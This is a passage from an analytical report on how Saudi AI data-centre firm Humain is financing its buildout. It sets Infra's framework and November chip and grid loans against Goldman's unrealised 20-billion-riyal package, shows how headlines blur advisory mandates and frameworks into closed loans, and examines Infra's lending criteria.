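A loan that has closed is usually easy to recognise. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives the closing date of CoreWeave's $2.6 billion chip loan (10 August 2026), its length, the subsidiary that borrowed and the two banks that arranged it. CoreWeave has to publish such details because its shares trade on a stock exchange. Humain has no such duty, so its loans could close with less publicity.

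Even after financial close, the borrower may not have received any money. CoreWeave, for example, has a "delayed draw" loan, which it can take in instalments as it buys equipment. The amount drawn normally appears in the borrower's accounts. Aramco's accounts may eventually give some idea of Humain's debts, since Aramco owns 49% of Humain.

Alvarez & Marsal describe a related financing in which Humain is the customer. The developer DataVolt expected to close about $500 million of financing for a 44 MW data centre in Riyadh after Humain agreed to take 36 MW. Banks expected to fund around three quarters of the cost. This suggests that Saudi banks will lend against Humain's promise to pay rent, which is a good sign for Humain's credit. But if Humain must pay whether or not it uses the space, its own lenders will count that rent as a fixed commitment, much like debt.

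### How headlines blur the stages

An article about the Goldman appointment was headlined *Humain Secures 20 Billion Riyals Financing for 2GW Riyadh Data Centers*, but its text reported only that Humain had "engaged Goldman Sachs to advise". Ismail made a similar but smaller error by changing "advise" to "arrange". The article also gave 2034 as the date for the 2 GW, which looks like a misreading, because Maccioni had mentioned 2034 as the date for Humain's much larger target.

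Coverage of Infra's January framework was similar. Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the agreement as non-binding in its second paragraph. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* also calls it non-binding in the text, but leaves "up to" out of the headline.

The word "secures" in a headline is sometimes accurate. Telecompaper's *DataBank secures USD 1.45 bln to support data centre expansion* is about an American company that had closed both an $800 million credit line maturing in 2031 and a $650 million addition to an existing construction loan in Texas. The details in the article are a better guide than the verb in the headline. An article that names the lender and gives a maturity date is probably about a real loan, but one that gives only a large sum and a purpose may be about a plan.

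A headline can also make the total cost of a project look like the size of a loan. Ismail (2025), in *Saudi Infrastructure Fund, anb finance SAR 1.32 bn 4 data centers*, reported on four data centres owned by Alfanar Projects, a Saudi company. The 1.32 billion riyals was the total investment in them, and Alfanar may have been paying part of it. Infra and Arab National Bank had signed a cooperation agreement to provide finance, possibly before any loan contract was signed.

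Humain has signed $667 million of loans, in November. The headline sums add up to $7.2 billion, almost eleven times as much: $5.3 billion from the Goldman story, $1.2 billion from the January framework and the $667 million in loans. That total also counts some of Infra's money twice, because the November loans grew out of the framework.

### From Infra's framework to two loans

Alongside the January framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals and 250 MW, Humain and Infra agreed to explore a platform for Saudi and foreign institutions to invest in data centres, according to Infra's press release (reproduced in SpaceDaily, 2026). The BSF Capital fund announced later resembles this idea and covers the same capacity, but neither company has publicly connected the two.

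Infra's chief executive, Esmail Alsallom, told Asharq Al-Awsat in an interview republished by GulfBase (2026) that the fund supports projects that are too large, too long-term or too risky for commercial lenders. He said that data centres often need money before they qualify for ordinary loans, and that he wanted to avoid crowding out commercial lenders. On this account, a loan from Infra may even suggest that Humain was not yet ready for a commercial one.

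The two loans of 8 November were the first under Infra's AI Data Center Financing Program, according to CairoScene. Of the 2.5 billion riyals, up to 1.1 billion is for about 25 MW of chips and up to 1.4 billion is for grid works serving up to 1 GW. The chip loan covers only a tenth of the framework's 250 MW. Neither loan is for data centre buildings, so Humain has to pay for those some other way. The framework has 2 billion riyals left, if Infra is still willing to lend it. At the cost per MW implied by the chip loan, chips for the other 225 MW would cost about 9.9 billion riyals, nearly five times the amount left.

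Arab News reported that the governor of PIF and the economy minister, who chairs Infra, attended the signing. A state lender can still negotiate hard, but outsiders can't know whether Infra did without seeing the terms.

### What Humain and Infra have not disclosed

Humain and Infra have not published how much Humain has drawn, or the price, length and security of the loans. Nexithon Technologies calls this normal at an early stage. But the terms matter to anyone using the loans to judge what a commercial lender might offer.

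The interest rate would show how much help Humain is getting. If Infra charged 5% on the chip loan and a commercial lender would have charged 9%, Humain would save 44 million riyals in the first year on a fully drawn loan. The loan would then include a subsidy, and a private lender could not be expected to offer the same terms.

The length of the loan matters most for the chips. At 7% interest, Humain would pay about 268 million riyals a year to repay 1.1 billion over five years, or 157 million a year over ten. But with the ten-year loan, it would still owe about 640 million riyals after five years, when the chips might be worth very little.

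Infra's collateral could affect every later lender. If Infra could seize the substation and a bank had lent against the data centre next to it, a default by Humain might leave the bank with a building that has no power supply. Lenders avoid this by agreeing in advance who can seize what and promising to keep essential services running for each other. These agreements take time to negotiate, so a bank considering a loan for Humain's buildings would want to see Infra's contracts first.

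Nexithon Technologies describes Aramco's balance sheet as "the collateral" for the loans. No public document supports that, and Aramco has not announced a guarantee.

A fully drawn grid loan would be better evidence of construction than of Humain's belief that demand is real, although Nexithon Technologies suggests it would show that belief. Humain has to build much of a substation before the first customer can use it, so it could draw the whole loan while most of the 1 GW had no tenant.

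### Infra's lending criteria

Infra offers project finance and loans for capital spending, according to Nexithon Technologies, which lists Infra's published criteria. A project must have at least 10 MW of IT load and be in a designated AI data centre hub. It must also have access to undersea cables and the national fibre network without being tied to one telecoms company. The 10 MW minimum would have excluded most small data centres. Alfanar's four, for example, have 19.2 MW between them.

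Two of the criteria concern the building. It must meet at least the Tier III standard, which means staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service for maintenance without switching off the computers. The borrower need only make its best effort to meet the second criterion, a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or lower. This is the total power a data centre uses divided by the power its computers use, so 1.4 means overheads add 40%. Missing this target would probably not put the loan in default.

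The most important criterion for Humain is that customers for at least half of the project's capacity must be under contract or "in advanced negotiation" at financial close. For the 25 MW of chips, that means 12.5 MW, which Humain's own cloud could take if Infra accepts Humain as its own customer. It is unclear how Infra applies the rule to a grid connection, which has no tenants of its own. Applied to 1 GW, the rule would require 500 MW.

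The words "in advanced negotiation" make the rule much easier to meet. For the first 250 MW, Humain would need 125 MW. Luma's 100 MW, the largest amount that Amin has described as contracted, would fall short, but Humain would pass easily if the Together AI partnership counted as an advanced negotiation. It could even pass for the full 2 GW if Infra accepted every framework and announced plan, which total about 1.4 GW. Humain could therefore satisfy the rule without any signed contracts, and if the talks then failed, Infra would have lent against an empty data centre. Infra could protect itself by withholding the money until customers sign, as Blackstone did with Firmus, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

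Commercial lenders want more. Alvarez & Marsal advise developers to sign one strong customer for 60% to 80% of opening-day capacity, on a contract of at least seven years. For 250 MW, that would be 150 to 200 MW. They also recommend making a confirmed grid connection plan a condition of financial close. Infra's grid loan could help Humain with the grid connection, but not with signing a customer.

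*KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (MCIT, 2026), an investor brochure from the Saudi communications ministry, says Infra will finish assessing an application within four months. That period starts only when the applicant has supplied all the required information "in a satisfactory manner", so the whole process can take much longer. If Humain completed an application for the remaining 2 billion riyals in December 2026, it could expect an approval or rejection by April 2027.

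The same brochure advertises electricity prices fixed for 15 years, which would help Humain with lenders worried about rising tariffs. It also says that bringing a data centre to market with a full grid connection takes at most 27 to 30 months. If Humain began the grid works only when it signed the loan, the connection could take until the first half of 2029. Humain may have started well before signing, since construction at Al Sa'ad began in March 2026, and the ministry offers temporary power within six months so that building work can begin. Still, the loan doesn't show that 1 GW of power is close.

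### The Goldman package by December 2026

More than six months after the Reuters story, there was no public report of a signed loan, agreed terms or a group of lenders for the package. In September, Hancock described Humain as "lining up an IPO and billions in new capital", but that could include many things besides Goldman's work.

The silence is fairly strong evidence that no loan of 20 billion riyals has closed. Humain publicises its agreements early, including non-binding frameworks, and a minister attended the signing ceremony for its loans from Infra. The company would be unlikely to keep quiet about a loan eight times as large. A loan of that size would also probably involve dozens of banks, which would make it hard to keep secret. A first loan of a few hundred million riyals from one bank could more easily have gone unnoticed.

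It is much weaker evidence that work has stopped. Banks approach lenders under confidentiality agreements, and six months is not long for a new borrower. AirTrunk's Sydney loan took about four months from the first reports in June to financial close, but AirTrunk had finished campuses and lenders who already knew it. Humain and Infra took more than six months over a much smaller sum.

Humain also had good reasons to wait. Lenders would have wanted to know whether Aramco would become an owner, which was settled only in November. MEED reported in October that Humain was still inviting bids for its 100 MW data centre at Al Sa'ad, so lenders could not yet have known the building's final price. The Houthi attacks that began in July may have slowed the talks or made them more expensive. Humain may also have changed the size of the package or dropped it. Banks and their clients rarely announce the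 end of a mandate, so outsiders could not tell an abandoned package from one still in preparation.

Nothing public links Goldman to Infra's loans. Humain's framework with Infra dates from January, and Maccioni wrote in May that Humain had hired Goldman "recently", so Humain and Infra had probably agreed the outline before the bank was involved. CairoScene mentioned no adviser in its account of the signing. Humain is also unlikely to have needed an American bank to introduce it to Infra, a Saudi state fund.

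Goldman could still have helped to turn the framework into contracts. An adviser on a large financing would normally want to include cheap state loans, and the chip loan fits Maccioni's description of a package for data centres and GPUs. The grid loan fits less well, though a data centre needs a power connection. If both loans count towards the 20 billion riyals, Humain must still raise at least 17.5 billion.
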